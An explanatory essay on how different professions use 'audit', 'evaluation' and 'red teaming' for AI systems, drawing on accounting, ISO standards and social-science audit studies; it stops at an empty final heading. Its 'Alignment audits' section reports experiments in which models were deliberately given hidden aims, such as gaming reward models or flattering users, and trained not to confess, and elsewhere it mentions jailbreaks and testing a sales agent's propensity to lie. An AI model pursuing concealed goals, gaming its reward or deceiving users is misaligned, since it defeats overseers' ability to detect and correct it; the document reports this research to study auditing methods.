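# What "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" mean to the different groups that check AI systems

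## The three words and the groups that use them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a growing number of outsiders, check whether the systems work, are safe and comply with the law. They call this work auditing, evaluation or red teaming, but they disagree on what the three words mean. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the US civil-liberties organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) found that people sometimes use the words interchangeably and sometimes use them for quite distinct activities, and that this ambiguity contributes to mismatched expectations. "Assessment" is a neutral word for any such check.

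Suppose a company's website says that its customer-service chatbot was "audited, evaluated and red teamed". A machine-learning researcher would take "evaluated" to mean that the chatbot was scored on a set of test questions. A security engineer would take "red teamed" to mean that people tried to break into the company's servers as a criminal would. Someone at a certification body would wonder which standard the auditor applied, and a regulator would wonder whether any of this satisfies a legal duty. The statement could mislead all four, because it would still be true in some group's usage if the company had only paid a consultant to read its policies, run a public set of test questions, and asked twenty employees to spend an afternoon trying to make the chatbot say something rude.

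### Who does the checking

Machine-learning researchers want to know what an AI model can do and how it tends to behave. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare models. They also use "evaluation" to mean more than benchmarking. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term for any systematic assessment of a system's capabilities, behaviour, safety or real-world effects, but notes that some people mean only benchmarks. Many of these researchers work for the companies whose models they test. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), assessment organisations outside the companies are generally funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI developers, and some governments run their own testing institutes. Developers rely on the results when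 deciding whether to release a model. Governments and customers also read the results, but they usually know much less about how the testers got them.

Security engineers, who look for ways to break into systems, belong to the wider trade of software assurance, whose members check that programs meet their specifications and withstand attack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a cybersecurity red team tries to break into or damage a system by emulating a real attack, whereas prompting a chatbot into giving offensive replies may involve no hacking. In cybersecurity, the organisation being tested usually hires the red team and agrees the rules with it beforehand. The organisation's own engineers are the first to rely on the report, which ranks the weaknesses by severity and recommends repairs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares red teaming in cybersecurity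 and AI, credits security teams with a strong reporting culture and sets out duties for both sides. For instance, the host should protect good-faith testers from legal action and keep them informed about what happens to their findings. According to the paper, AI red teams often have no explicit arrangements of this kind.

A certification body checks whether something meets requirements written in advance. Its vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, two international organisations that publish technical standards. They call this activity conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The object can be a product, a process, a person, a claim or a whole organisation, and the result can be negative. ISO itself issues no certificates, according to its web page *Conformity assessment*, so a company has to get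 one from an outside body, which it normally pays. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" wherever auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine. Buyers, retailers and insurers rely on the certificate, mostly without seeing the evidence behind it.

The public relies on regulators to establish whether companies obey the law, and public money usually pays for their work. Regulators seldom carry out audits themselves. Governments more often set requirements and act on violations, so regulators depend heavily on assessments that others performed for other purposes. The kind of assessment they need varies. Bogen contrasts checking that a company has set up the risk-management system a statute demands with measuring unequal outcomes for possible use in a later discrimination case. The statutory check may need only a set of guidelines and a reasonably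 independent assessor, whereas a discrimination case needs a specific pattern of facts or a number above a threshold fixed beforehand.

All four groups have inherited part of what they mean by "audit" from two older professions, accounting and social science. For accountants, an audit is an independent examination that ends in an opinion, traditionally for investors. The large accounting firms now also sell AI audits, often under the name "assurance". Assurance means justified confidence in a claim and, in accounting, the service of providing that confidence at a stated level. For social scientists, an "audit study" is a field experiment. Researchers might, for example, send employers résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and count the replies. Mökander (2023) notes in *Auditing of AI* that professional auditors in industry aim to reassure, while activist researchers have used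 audit studies to expose injustice, generally without the cooperation of the people under study.

### What assessors examine, and how closely

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is the product that a company builds around it, with its filters, tools, data and users. The chatbot in the example is a system, and the company may well have bought the model inside it from another firm. Results for one may not hold for the other, because a filter can block harmful replies that the bare model would give, and a tool can let a harmless model issue refunds. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system or organisation from an assessment of one part. They found in January 2026 that outside assessments of the most advanced AI still concentrated on the model.

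Assessors also differ in whether they judge a system against a criterion, meaning a stated requirement or threshold. ISO/IEC calls this a "specified requirement", and an audit in the ISO/IEC sense cannot begin until somebody has defined it. Many evaluations have no criterion. If the chatbot answers 71 per cent of a benchmark's questions correctly, the score alone doesn't show whether that is good enough for the company's customers. Bogen recommends that evaluators decide what result would worry them before they run the test, so that they aren't tempted to decide afterwards that the result was fine.

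ISO/IEC classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the maker. A first-party assessment comes from the maker of the product or from the organisation under assessment. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the maker and has no such interest. An outside consultant who acts for the maker and under its control is still doing first-party work, so a company that says it brought in external experts is not necessarily claiming a third-party assessment. The scheme lists regulators that protect consumers among its examples of second parties, whereas Brundage and colleagues describe governments' own tests of AI models as third-party evaluations. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) observed that people with no ties to a company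 are free to raise concerns but often lack the technical access needed to verify them.

Different levels of access let assessors find different things. With query-only access, also called black-box access, an assessor can type inputs and read outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say this level has revealed dangerous abilities and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. But an assessor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend a good deal on how skilfully they write prompts. Fine-tuning access lets the assessor train the model further on chosen data. This can reveal behaviour that ordinary prompting does not, and it gives a more reliable estimate of the most a determined user could get the model to do. Assessors who can inspect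 the model's internal computations can use still more methods.

Access to internal documents is separate from access to the model, since a company can grant either without the other. The documents might include summaries of the training data, the company's own test results, incident records or board minutes. Evaluators can often use them to work out what a test result means. If the chatbot declines to answer a dangerous question, its system prompt, the standing instructions the company has given it, may show whether it was unable to answer or had been told not to. Charnock and colleagues count time as a further dimension of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, testers can run their existing tools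 but can rarely build new ones or repeat a failed test.

### Six questions

These distinctions reduce to six questions a reader can ask about any assessment: what the assessors examined, what criteria they used, who they were, what access they had, what they produced, and what follows from it. For example, the word "audited" in the chatbot company's statement could refer to a certification body's audit of the company's procedures, or to an audit study in which university researchers sent the chatbot identical complaints under different customers' names.

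| Question | Certification audit | Audit study |
|---|---|---|
| What is examined? | The company's procedures for building and monitoring its AI products | The chatbot's replies |
| Against what criteria? | The clauses of a published standard | A norm of equal treatment: replies should not vary with the customer's apparent sex or ethnicity |
| By whom? | An independent certification body, which the company pays | Academics who have no contract with the company |
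| With what access? | Internal documents and staff interviews, perhaps without a single query to the chatbot | Queries only, through the public website |
| What comes out? | A certificate, with a confidential report | A published estimate of the difference in treatment, with its margin of error |
| What follows from it? | The company gains or loses the certificate, and a buyer learns that the procedures meet the standard | Nothing automatic; a reader learns how the chatbot treated these messages in the weeks of the study |

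The two audits cover entirely different questions, so the company could earn the certificate and do badly in the study in the same month without either result casting doubt on the other.

"Red teamed" similarly covers different kinds of exercise. Some, Bogen notes, aim to discover harms that nobody foresaw, and these call for a wide mix of testers who are free to use the system as real people would. Others test whether a particular safeguard holds, and these do better with specialists, who may work to a fixed protocol and a precise definition of failure. The first kind yields a list of unforeseen harms and the second may yield a failure rate, but neither proves that a product is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, and that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds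 of attack and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly.

Different words can also describe the same work. Some red teaming is now automated, with software that sends a model large numbers of hostile prompts and counts how many succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes such methods as making red teaming harder to distinguish from safety benchmarking. The chatbot company could have run one automated test and reported it as both red teaming and evaluation.

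### Harmless and harmful variation

Much of this looseness is harmless. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard. Machine-learning researchers use "test data" to mean inputs that were not used in training, whereas the outline uses "testing" to mean a kind of evaluation. Readers can tell the two uses apart, and NIST sees no problem with the overlap. It is more concerned about "red teaming", because some common uses in AI conflict with other uses, both in AI and in other fields. ISO/IEC calls an audit an "assessment" when the organisation being audited is a certification body seeking accreditation, but this doesn't mislead anyone.

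Variation is harmful when it changes what a reader may conclude (the sixth question) and the reader can't tell that it has. Brundage et al. and Charnock et al. published their accounts of access in the same month and had two authors in common, but they sorted the levels differently. Charnock et al. class fine-tuning on custom data as "grey-box" access, while Brundage et al. class it as "outside-the-box" access. Seeing the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering, is black-box access in Charnock et al. and grey-box access in Brundage et al. These differences are harmless if an evaluation report lists what the evaluators could see and do. But if it mentions only "black-box access", readers can't tell whether anyone looked at the reasoning, which can help show whether a model failed a dangerous task or refused it.

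People can also agree on a word and discover only later that they mean different things by it. Bogen described advocates who all supported "auditing" until it emerged that some were thinking of the most advanced general-purpose models and others of classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. In purchasing, the misunderstanding may never surface. The chatbot company's twenty employees tried provocative prompts but did not test the login page or the patient database. A hospital that understands "red teamed" in the security engineer's sense may believe that someone has already attacked both, and decide not to pay for such an attack.

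## What counts as an audit

The word "audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing, and the Romans used it for official examinations of spoken accounts. Auditors later examined written records too. Mökander traces the practice through modern accounting, safety engineering and the social sciences. Certification bodies use the word in a fourth sense, to mean a check on how an organisation runs itself. People who audit AI systems have borrowed from all four, often without stating which they mean.

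### Accounting: an opinion on someone else's statement

In a financial audit, a company's directors write a statement about its finances and an accountant gives an opinion on that statement. The practice developed because shareholders needed to hold the managers of large companies to account. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required directors to give investors audited accounts.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the profession's international standards. Under its framework for assurance work (IAASB, 2021), every engagement has three parties: the party responsible for the thing under examination, the accountant, and the people who will use the report. A company can use a report on itself, but it can't be the only user. The accountant compares the company's statement with the evidence, using criteria that the users can also see. The criteria may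 be accounting rules, a law, a contract or the company's own code of conduct, but not vague descriptions of what people expect. Accountants can also give assurance on non-financial subjects, such as the capacity of a factory or the effectiveness of an IT system, so in principle they can do the same for a developer's statement about its AI product.

Accountants give assurance at two levels. For reasonable assurance, the level of a financial audit, the accountant reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, for instance that the company complied with a given law "in all material respects". An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's users. Reasonable assurance is not certainty, because accountants test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. For limited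 assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error. A limited-assurance report must still raise users' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential. The level can be anywhere from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so two such reports may rest on very different amounts of work.

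Two of the framework's rules are important for AI. If a company withholds evidence that the accountant needs, the accountant can't give a clean conclusion, and can't switch from reasonable to limited assurance to avoid the problem. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined. The accountant offers no view on whether the process will keep working, which is a serious limit when a company keeps updating its product.

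The IAASB also says that accountants who report on other kinds of work should avoid using "audit", "assurance" or "review" inappropriately, because this could confuse readers. Consulting is one example, since its results are generally for the client alone. Another is an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which the accountant carries out steps agreed with the client beforehand and reports the facts found, without drawing a conclusion.

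### Safety and management systems: practice against requirements

Safety auditing developed in nineteenth-century British industry, where unions demanded protection from injury and death at work. A safety auditor checks whether a business follows its own policies and the law. Unlike an accountant, the auditor may have no statement to check, so they visit the site, work through checklists and interview staff. Most accidents in engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mishandling rather than broken components, so safety auditors also look at an organisation's culture. The independent auditors Mökander describes are members of, or certified by, bodies such as the British Safety Council. They depend on the business's cooperation and often struggle to get the evidence they need. An audit can also become a box-ticking exercise, which may increase the danger by giving people a false sense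 of security.

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run part of its work, such as quality control. The usual guide to auditing one is ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, now in its fourth edition (2026). An audit in this sense is a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are fulfilled. The criteria can come from a published standard, a statute, a contract or the organisation's own policies. Each finding records conformity or nonconformity with a requirement, and the auditor weighs all the findings to reach a conclusion. Whether anything follows depends on who asked for the audit. A certification body may grant or refuse a certificate, while a company's own managers may simply correct the fault.

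An organisation can audit itself under these guidelines, which ISO calls a first-party audit. An accountant could not offer the result as assurance to the public if the company were its only reader. The guidelines also class audits by regulators as third-party audits, but ISO/IEC's general scheme counts some regulators as second parties. Even within one family of standards, then, the term "third-party audit" doesn't fully identify who did the audit.

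### Social science: a field experiment

Social scientists have run audit studies since the 1950s, often to detect discrimination that people would not admit to. Unlike accountants, they have no statement to verify and usually no client.

The best-known example is a hiring experiment in Boston and Chicago, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). The researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious résumés. For most advertisements they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and in each pair they randomly gave one a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively African-American name. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names that people didn't reliably link to the intended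 race. They then counted the invitations to interview that employers left in voicemail boxes.

Résumés with white names drew a callback 9.65 per cent of the time and those with African-American names 6.45 per cent, so white names received about 50 per cent more callbacks. A white name raised the callback rate by as much as eight extra years of experience did. A better résumé raised the rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white names but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for African-American names, and the latter increase could be due to chance.

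Since the researchers assigned the names at random, the gap is strong evidence that the names caused it. But the experiment measured callbacks rather than job offers or pay, and it varied names rather than race itself. Some employers may not have noticed the race a name suggested. The results are also evidence about a job market more than about any one employer. In 83 per cent of cases nobody got a callback, and with at most four applications per advertisement, a single employer's choice could easily be due to chance.

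Bertrand and Mullainathan used "audit study" only for studies in which pairs of live actors go to interviews. They thought these studies had serious weaknesses: no two actors are identical, the actors know the study's purpose and may behave accordingly, and the cost keeps samples small. They didn't use the term for their own experiment, whose method built on "correspondence testing". Later writers, including Mökander, have used "audit study" for both kinds of study.

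### How the traditions entered AI

An algorithm is in one respect easier to audit than an employer, because a researcher can send thousands of matched applications to the same program and so produce evidence about that particular system. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), presented at a conference in Seattle in May 2014, described research methods for detecting discrimination on internet platforms, and the academic literature on AI auditing followed. Researchers already ran offline audits to help enforce the US Fair Housing Act. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method online, replacing the human testers with "sock puppets", fake online profiles built to look like users from a particular demographic group.

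Some researchers later defined the algorithm audit by this method. Metaxa and colleagues (2021), whom Mökander quotes, describe it as repeatedly and systematically querying an algorithm and drawing inferences about its hidden workings from the outputs. Auditors don't need the company's permission to do this, but if they see only the outputs, they may not find out why they are unequal.

In 2020, Raji and colleagues used "audit" for a company's checks on its own AI systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2020 framework as one for organisations to audit themselves, with evaluation throughout a system's life. An internal auditor can read design documents, question the engineers and object before the company releases the product. But the company controls both the auditor and the report.

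Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, designed a procedure for both internal and external auditors and tried it on systems from two organisations. They adapted it from the auditing of information systems, where an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports. Some of the evidence comes from documents that the developers disclose, and the auditor has to rely on their accuracy. An auditor with access to the database or the model can check those documents and run experiments. Benbouzid and colleagues point out that testing a system against its developers' own definition of quality can't reveal what the developers overlooked. They therefore allow auditors to devise their own tests, though this makes audits harder to compare.

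Mökander divides AI audits into two kinds. A technology-oriented audit looks at an AI system's properties and capabilities, typically by feeding it different inputs and examining the outputs. It is modelled on the audit study and can show, for example, that a hiring tool favours men. A process-oriented audit looks at how the provider governs its work, including how it trains staff, assembles data, tests products before release and monitors them afterwards. It is modelled on safety and management-system audits and can show, for example, that nobody checked the training data. Mökander argues that a good procedure needs both, but found in 2023 that researchers working on one kind seldom talked to those working on the other.

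### Definitions, and what they leave out

Mökander's own definition allows the subject of an audit to be a person, an organisation, a technical system or a combination of these, so long as the auditor is operationally independent and has a baseline to judge against. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) also includes a purpose, defining an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target, against articulated expectations, with the explicit or implicit aim of accountability. "Independent" here means separate from the team that engineered the system, so a company's own employees can qualify. The target must be concrete, ideally a product in use, although a widely used open-source model or dataset can stand in for a product that researchers can't access. The expectations can range from a loose list of ethical principles to an exact numerical threshold.

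This definition covers the 2018 study in which Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender were much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. The programs were real products, and the study held them to an expectation of equal accuracy. The definition also covers the kind of internal audit that Raji and colleagues proposed, if the auditors are sufficiently separate from the engineers. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment would probably not qualify, even ignoring that it involved no AI, because it had no identified target. Birhane and colleagues also excluded papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract or test hypothetical models that their authors trained, but they counted studies that never used the word "audit". They found 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 that met their definition.

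A certification audit is a less clear case. It has a named target and clear expectations, but a company may commission it mainly to win customers, and it is debatable whether that amounts to accountability. Metaxa and colleagues' definition would exclude it, along with any audit that consists of reading documents or source code.

Birhane and colleagues also use "internal" and "external" in a way that could mislead someone from a certification body. They call an auditor internal if the auditor has a contract with the audited organisation. They give as an example the "independent auditors" in the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. An external auditor has no contract, and is typically a researcher or campaigner. ISO calls an audit internal when the organisation conducts it, or has someone conduct it on its behalf, and external when it comes from a customer or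 an independent auditing body. An outside certifier that the company pays is therefore external under ISO's definition but internal under the one Birhane and colleagues use.

Kim and colleagues use "audit" more narrowly, for a check on a system's outcomes that mostly happens after release and is somewhat punitive in spirit. They use "assurance" for constructive work that covers both process and outcomes throughout a system's life. They present this as the usage of business accounting, but the IAASB treats audits as one type of assurance engagement, and its assurance engagements may address an outcome, a process or both. Accountants distinguish types of assurance by how much confidence the report gives. A buyer who learned the terms from Kim and colleagues could read "limited assurance" on an accountant's report and expect months of collaboration with the developers, when the phrase describes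 a weaker conclusion.

### Alignment audits

AI laboratories have recently given "audit" a meaning that it had in none of the older professions. In an alignment audit, investigators search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, such as an aim that it conceals from its users. They don't start with a list of requirements, because they are looking for something nobody has described yet.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports a blind experiment on whether such a search can succeed. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim or how the training had worked. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the aim, and the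 fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The experiment shows that an alignment audit can work, but it tested only one model with one planted aim, so it gives little idea how often an audit would succeed.

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions tried to measure that. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, and built one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and confession training. The investigator was an AI agent running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it made ten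 guesses at the planted behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right.

Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Its best tool raised the rate to 58 per cent. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, where success exceeded 80 per cent. The gain was modest for models trained on demonstrations and largely disappeared when these had also had the stronger training against confession. Tools for inspecting a model's internals did less well, and one designed to steer the target towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent.

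This seems to conflict with the 2025 experiment, in which only the team without access to internals failed. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often underused a tool, mistook noise for evidence or failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. Skilled people might get more from the same access. The success rates also overstate the agent's ability in one respect, because it knew there was a planted behaviour to find, which an auditor of a real model doesn't know. And since all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the rates can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless one.

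Birhane and colleagues would not count either experiment as an audit, because they exclude prototypes that researchers train for the purpose. Both experiments test auditing methods. If a laboratory used the same methods on a model it was about to release, with a separate team whose findings could stop the release, the work could meet their definition. It would fit ISO's definition less well, because that calls for a requirement to compare the evidence with. "The model has no hidden aims" could serve as one, but no auditor has yet shown how much searching would justify certifying that a model meets it.

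### One hiring tool, four audits

Suppose a company sells a program that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The company publishes the proportion of men and women that the program shortlisted last year, and promises that a recruiter reviews every rejection. Four auditors, each from a different tradition, examine the program in the same year. The figures and sentences below are invented, but an auditor in the relevant tradition could honestly sign each sentence.

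| Auditor | Work done | Sentence the auditor could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Recalculates the published rates from a sample of the company's records | "In our opinion, the company has calculated its shortlisting rates, in all material respects, by the method it published." |
| Safety auditor | Visits recruiters, interviews them and follows 40 rejections through the files | "A recruiter reviewed 34 of the 40 rejections we sampled, as company policy requires; nobody reviewed the other six." |
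| Management-system auditor | Compares the company's procedures and records with the clauses of a standard | "The company's procedures for developing and monitoring the tool conform to the standard, with one minor nonconformity." |
| Social scientist | Submits 4,000 matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name | "From March to May, the tool shortlisted applications with men's names 4 percentage points more often than identical ones with women's names." |

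All four sentences could be true at once. The accountant's opinion means that the published rates are correct, but correct rates could still show that the tool shortlists far fewer women. At limited assurance, the accountant would say only that nothing had come up to suggest a material error. The safety auditor has found a broken promise but doesn't know whether the six unreviewed applicants deserved an interview. The management-system auditor may have confirmed that the company measures bias every quarter without judging the measurements. Only the social scientist has tested whether an applicant's name changes the outcome, but the test used fictitious applications, so its result may not match the gap among real applicants.

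When an employer reads that the tool "passed an independent audit", the phrase could refer to any of the first three. It might even refer to the safety auditor's report, if the company counted 34 out of 40 as a pass. A legal duty narrows the options. New York City, for example, requires a bias audit of such tools, so the management-system audit would not be enough by itself.

### Whether a paid, cooperative audit deserves the name

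In three of these four cases, the company probably chose the auditor, paid the fee and opened its files. Some critics think this disqualifies the result. Sloane argued in 2021 that audits commissioned by technology companies are not independent enough. Birhane and colleagues still call contracted work an audit, but observe that contracted auditors typically seek to limit the company's liability, while auditors without a contract try to identify harm to the people they represent. Mökander credits Bandy, who wrote the 2021 literature review *Problematic Machine Behavior*, with the related point that outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim to have been audited without agreed standards.

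The main argument for cooperation is that auditors without a contract struggle to get the information they need. Companies may also retaliate against them or attack their methods. The sociologist of auditing Michael Power, on whom Mökander draws, held that audits need independence but are most effective when both sides work towards a common goal. Benbouzid and colleagues note that even an internal audit has some value, because it encourages a company to document its data, models and risks, which gives a later auditor something to examine. But Power also wrote that the primary function of a financial audit is to produce comfort, and critics fear that paid AI audits will do the same.

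A check can count as an audit even if the company being checked pays for it, since companies pay for audits of their own accounts. Such payment can threaten an auditor's independence, and the IAASB warns accounting firms against winning audits with unrealistically low fees and against putting too much effort into selling other services to the companies they audit. Accountants must decline or resign if nothing can reduce a threat to their independence to an acceptable level. Outside inspectors also review audits, and authorities need to be able to withdraw a firm's licence. AI auditing has few such safeguards so far. In 2026, Kim and colleagues described standard training and accreditation for AI auditors as still at an early stage. A government could also choose and pay the auditor of a private company's AI system.

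The accountants' rules provide a more useful test than who paid. In an assurance engagement, the accountant chooses the procedures, does more if something suspicious turns up, and writes for someone besides the client. A paid audit of an AI system can meet all three conditions. If the developer chooses the tests and is the only reader of the results, an accountant would have to call the work consulting or agreed-upon procedures, even if it is careful and worth the fee.

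## What counts as an evaluation

Machine-learning researchers use "evaluation" even more loosely than auditors use "audit". They may mean an afternoon's work in which a program marks a model's answers to a few hundred multiple-choice questions, or a year-long study of what happens when hospital staff have the model on their phones. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society, in order to inform decisions about their use. This definition doesn't require a criterion or an independent evaluator, but it excludes research into a model's inner workings, so the parts of an alignment audit that inspect them would not count.

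### Evals, benchmarks and trials

A glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* records how usage of these terms varies. It describes benchmarks and red teaming as methods that examine what a model does. A randomised controlled trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the AI and compares how they do. Only the trial can show that access to AI caused people to do better or worse. A model can score highly on a medical benchmark while doctors who consult it make no better diagnoses than before, perhaps because they ignore its correct answers.

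"Evals" is harder to define. According to the glossary, AI developers most often use the word for benchmark-style tests, though some people include red teaming and studies of human users. Burden and colleagues treat benchmarking as a separate tradition and use "evals" for safety testing that is typically adversarial and interactive, and that relies on human judgement because there is no answer key. So when a company says its model "passed our evals", it may mean that the model scored well on automated tests, or that testers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and were satisfied with what they saw.

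Even a narrower term such as "uplift" has several meanings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has used it when discussing whether AI would help bad actors carry out harmful tasks. RAND, an American research organisation, has used it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The AI company OpenAI used it in a 2024 report for an improvement from one version of a model to another, with no human participants. The glossary recommends "treatment effect" instead, because a trial may also show that AI made people worse at their work.

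### Maps of the field

Burden and colleagues tried to classify the different kinds of evaluation by recording the goals, methods and research culture of more than 125 papers. They identified six traditions, one of which is named after TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), the umbrella term used in US government engineering.

| Tradition | What its researchers typically do | Papers |
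|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Score systems on the same tasks in order to compare them | 72 |
| Exploratory | Build tasks to test a hypothesis about how a system reasons | 18 |
| Construct-oriented | Use methods from psychology to infer an underlying ability from a pattern of answers | 15 |
| Evals | Try to provoke unsafe behaviour, often by red teaming | 13 |
| TEVV | Establish bounds or guarantees on safety and reliability | 10 |
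| Real-world impact | Measure what changes when people use a system | 4 |

A few papers appear in more than one row. The counts show only roughly how common each tradition is, because Burden and colleagues sought out varied work and acknowledge that benchmarking may be overrepresented. They found that developers of the most advanced models commonly combine benchmarking with evals, but other combinations are rare.

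The traditions also summarise behaviour differently. Benchmarks usually report an average, whereas evals often report an extreme, such as the most dangerous reply anyone obtained. If a chatbot gives sound advice 999 times and lethal advice once, its average score will be very good, and a hospital that sees only that score won't learn about the lethal reply.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks a single evaluation into parts rather than sorting papers into traditions. It lists seven elements: the target, the task, the system under test, the inputs, the method for judging the outputs, the measurement, and the analysis of results. These elements can describe a benchmark or a red-teaming exercise equally well. They also prompt evaluators to record details that change the result, such as which tools the model had and how much computing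 power it could use. The framework leaves out studies of a system's effects on people after release, which Burden and colleagues treat as a separate tradition.

Carro and colleagues use "evaluation criteria" to mean the qualities that make an output good, such as correctness or fluency. A certification body would use "criteria" to mean the requirements a product has to meet. If it asked a machine-learning team for an evaluation's criteria, it might receive a marking scheme that sets out what counts as a correct answer but not how many correct answers a system needs to pass.

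*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) offers a third classification, which orders methods by how far they look beyond a system's immediate output. Benchmarking is at one end and covers only that output. Programme evaluation is at the other, with questions such as how AI will change different kinds of employment over time. However, *Principles and Guidelines* describes much programme evaluation as little more than a comparison of before and after, which is weak evidence of cause, so this method may give the least certain answers.

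### Capability and propensity

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues made a similar distinction between "dangerous capability evaluations" and "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. Suppose a model is working as a sales agent. Testers could measure its capability to deceive by instructing it to mislead a customer and checking whether the customer believes it. They could measure its propensity to deceive by giving it an ordinary sales target and counting how often it lies without being told to.

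Capability and propensity evaluations need nearly opposite conditions. In a capability evaluation, testers help the model as much as they can, with tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training, to find out the most it could do. One genuine success can be enough to show that the model has the capability. AISI credited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the first model to solve an earlier simulated attack on a company, although it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. In a propensity evaluation, helping the model in these ways would spoil the result. Testers need realistic conditions and many runs, since a single lie shows that the model can lie but not how often it does. A low rate of lying is also ambiguous, because the model may be honest or just bad at lying.

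People also disagree about the scope of "capability evaluation". Burden and colleagues point out that developers and regulators use the term for tests of whether a system is safe to release, while companies that buy AI use it for tests of whether a system can take over particular tasks. Developers have an incentive to test carefully for useful abilities, since careless tests make their product look worse, but careless tests for dangerous abilities make it look safer. A reassuring safety result therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried.

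### Audits of organisations, evaluations of products

Certification bodies use the terms more systematically, depending on what they certify. ISO/IEC 17021, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, calls their examination an audit, while ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, calls it an evaluation. Evaluation here means choosing what to examine and then establishing the facts, for example by testing samples or reviewing a design. People who took no part in the evaluation must then review the findings and decide whether to grant the certificate. A machine-learning researcher who tests a model and then declares it safe is combining the evaluation with the review and decision, which ISO/IEC 17065 requires different people to do.

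A product evaluation can include an audit of the manufacturer's production process, so the division between auditing organisations and evaluating products is not absolute. But AI researchers often ignore or reverse this division. A certification body would call Buolamwini and Gebru's study of gender classifiers an evaluation because it tested products, but researchers usually call it an audit. Researchers who score AI companies' safety policies often say they are "evaluating" the companies.

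The term has a stricter meaning still in security certification. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme published as ISO/IEC 15408, an evaluation is a laboratory's judgement of an IT product against a document called a security target. The security target lists the threats the product should resist, the assumptions made about its surroundings and the security functions it provides. The product's developer usually writes it, often from a template that a government or a group of customers has drawn up for that type of product. A laboratory licensed under a national scheme examines the design and tests the product. A certification body then checks the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

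The certificate can name one of seven assurance levels, which indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how serious a threat it can withstand. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed at level four. The template behind its security target assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, and covered only inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but it gave customers little reason to think that Windows 2000 could resist a determined attacker on the internet. They could have worked this out by reading the security target, but a benchmark score usually comes with no comparable document.

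### Verification and validation

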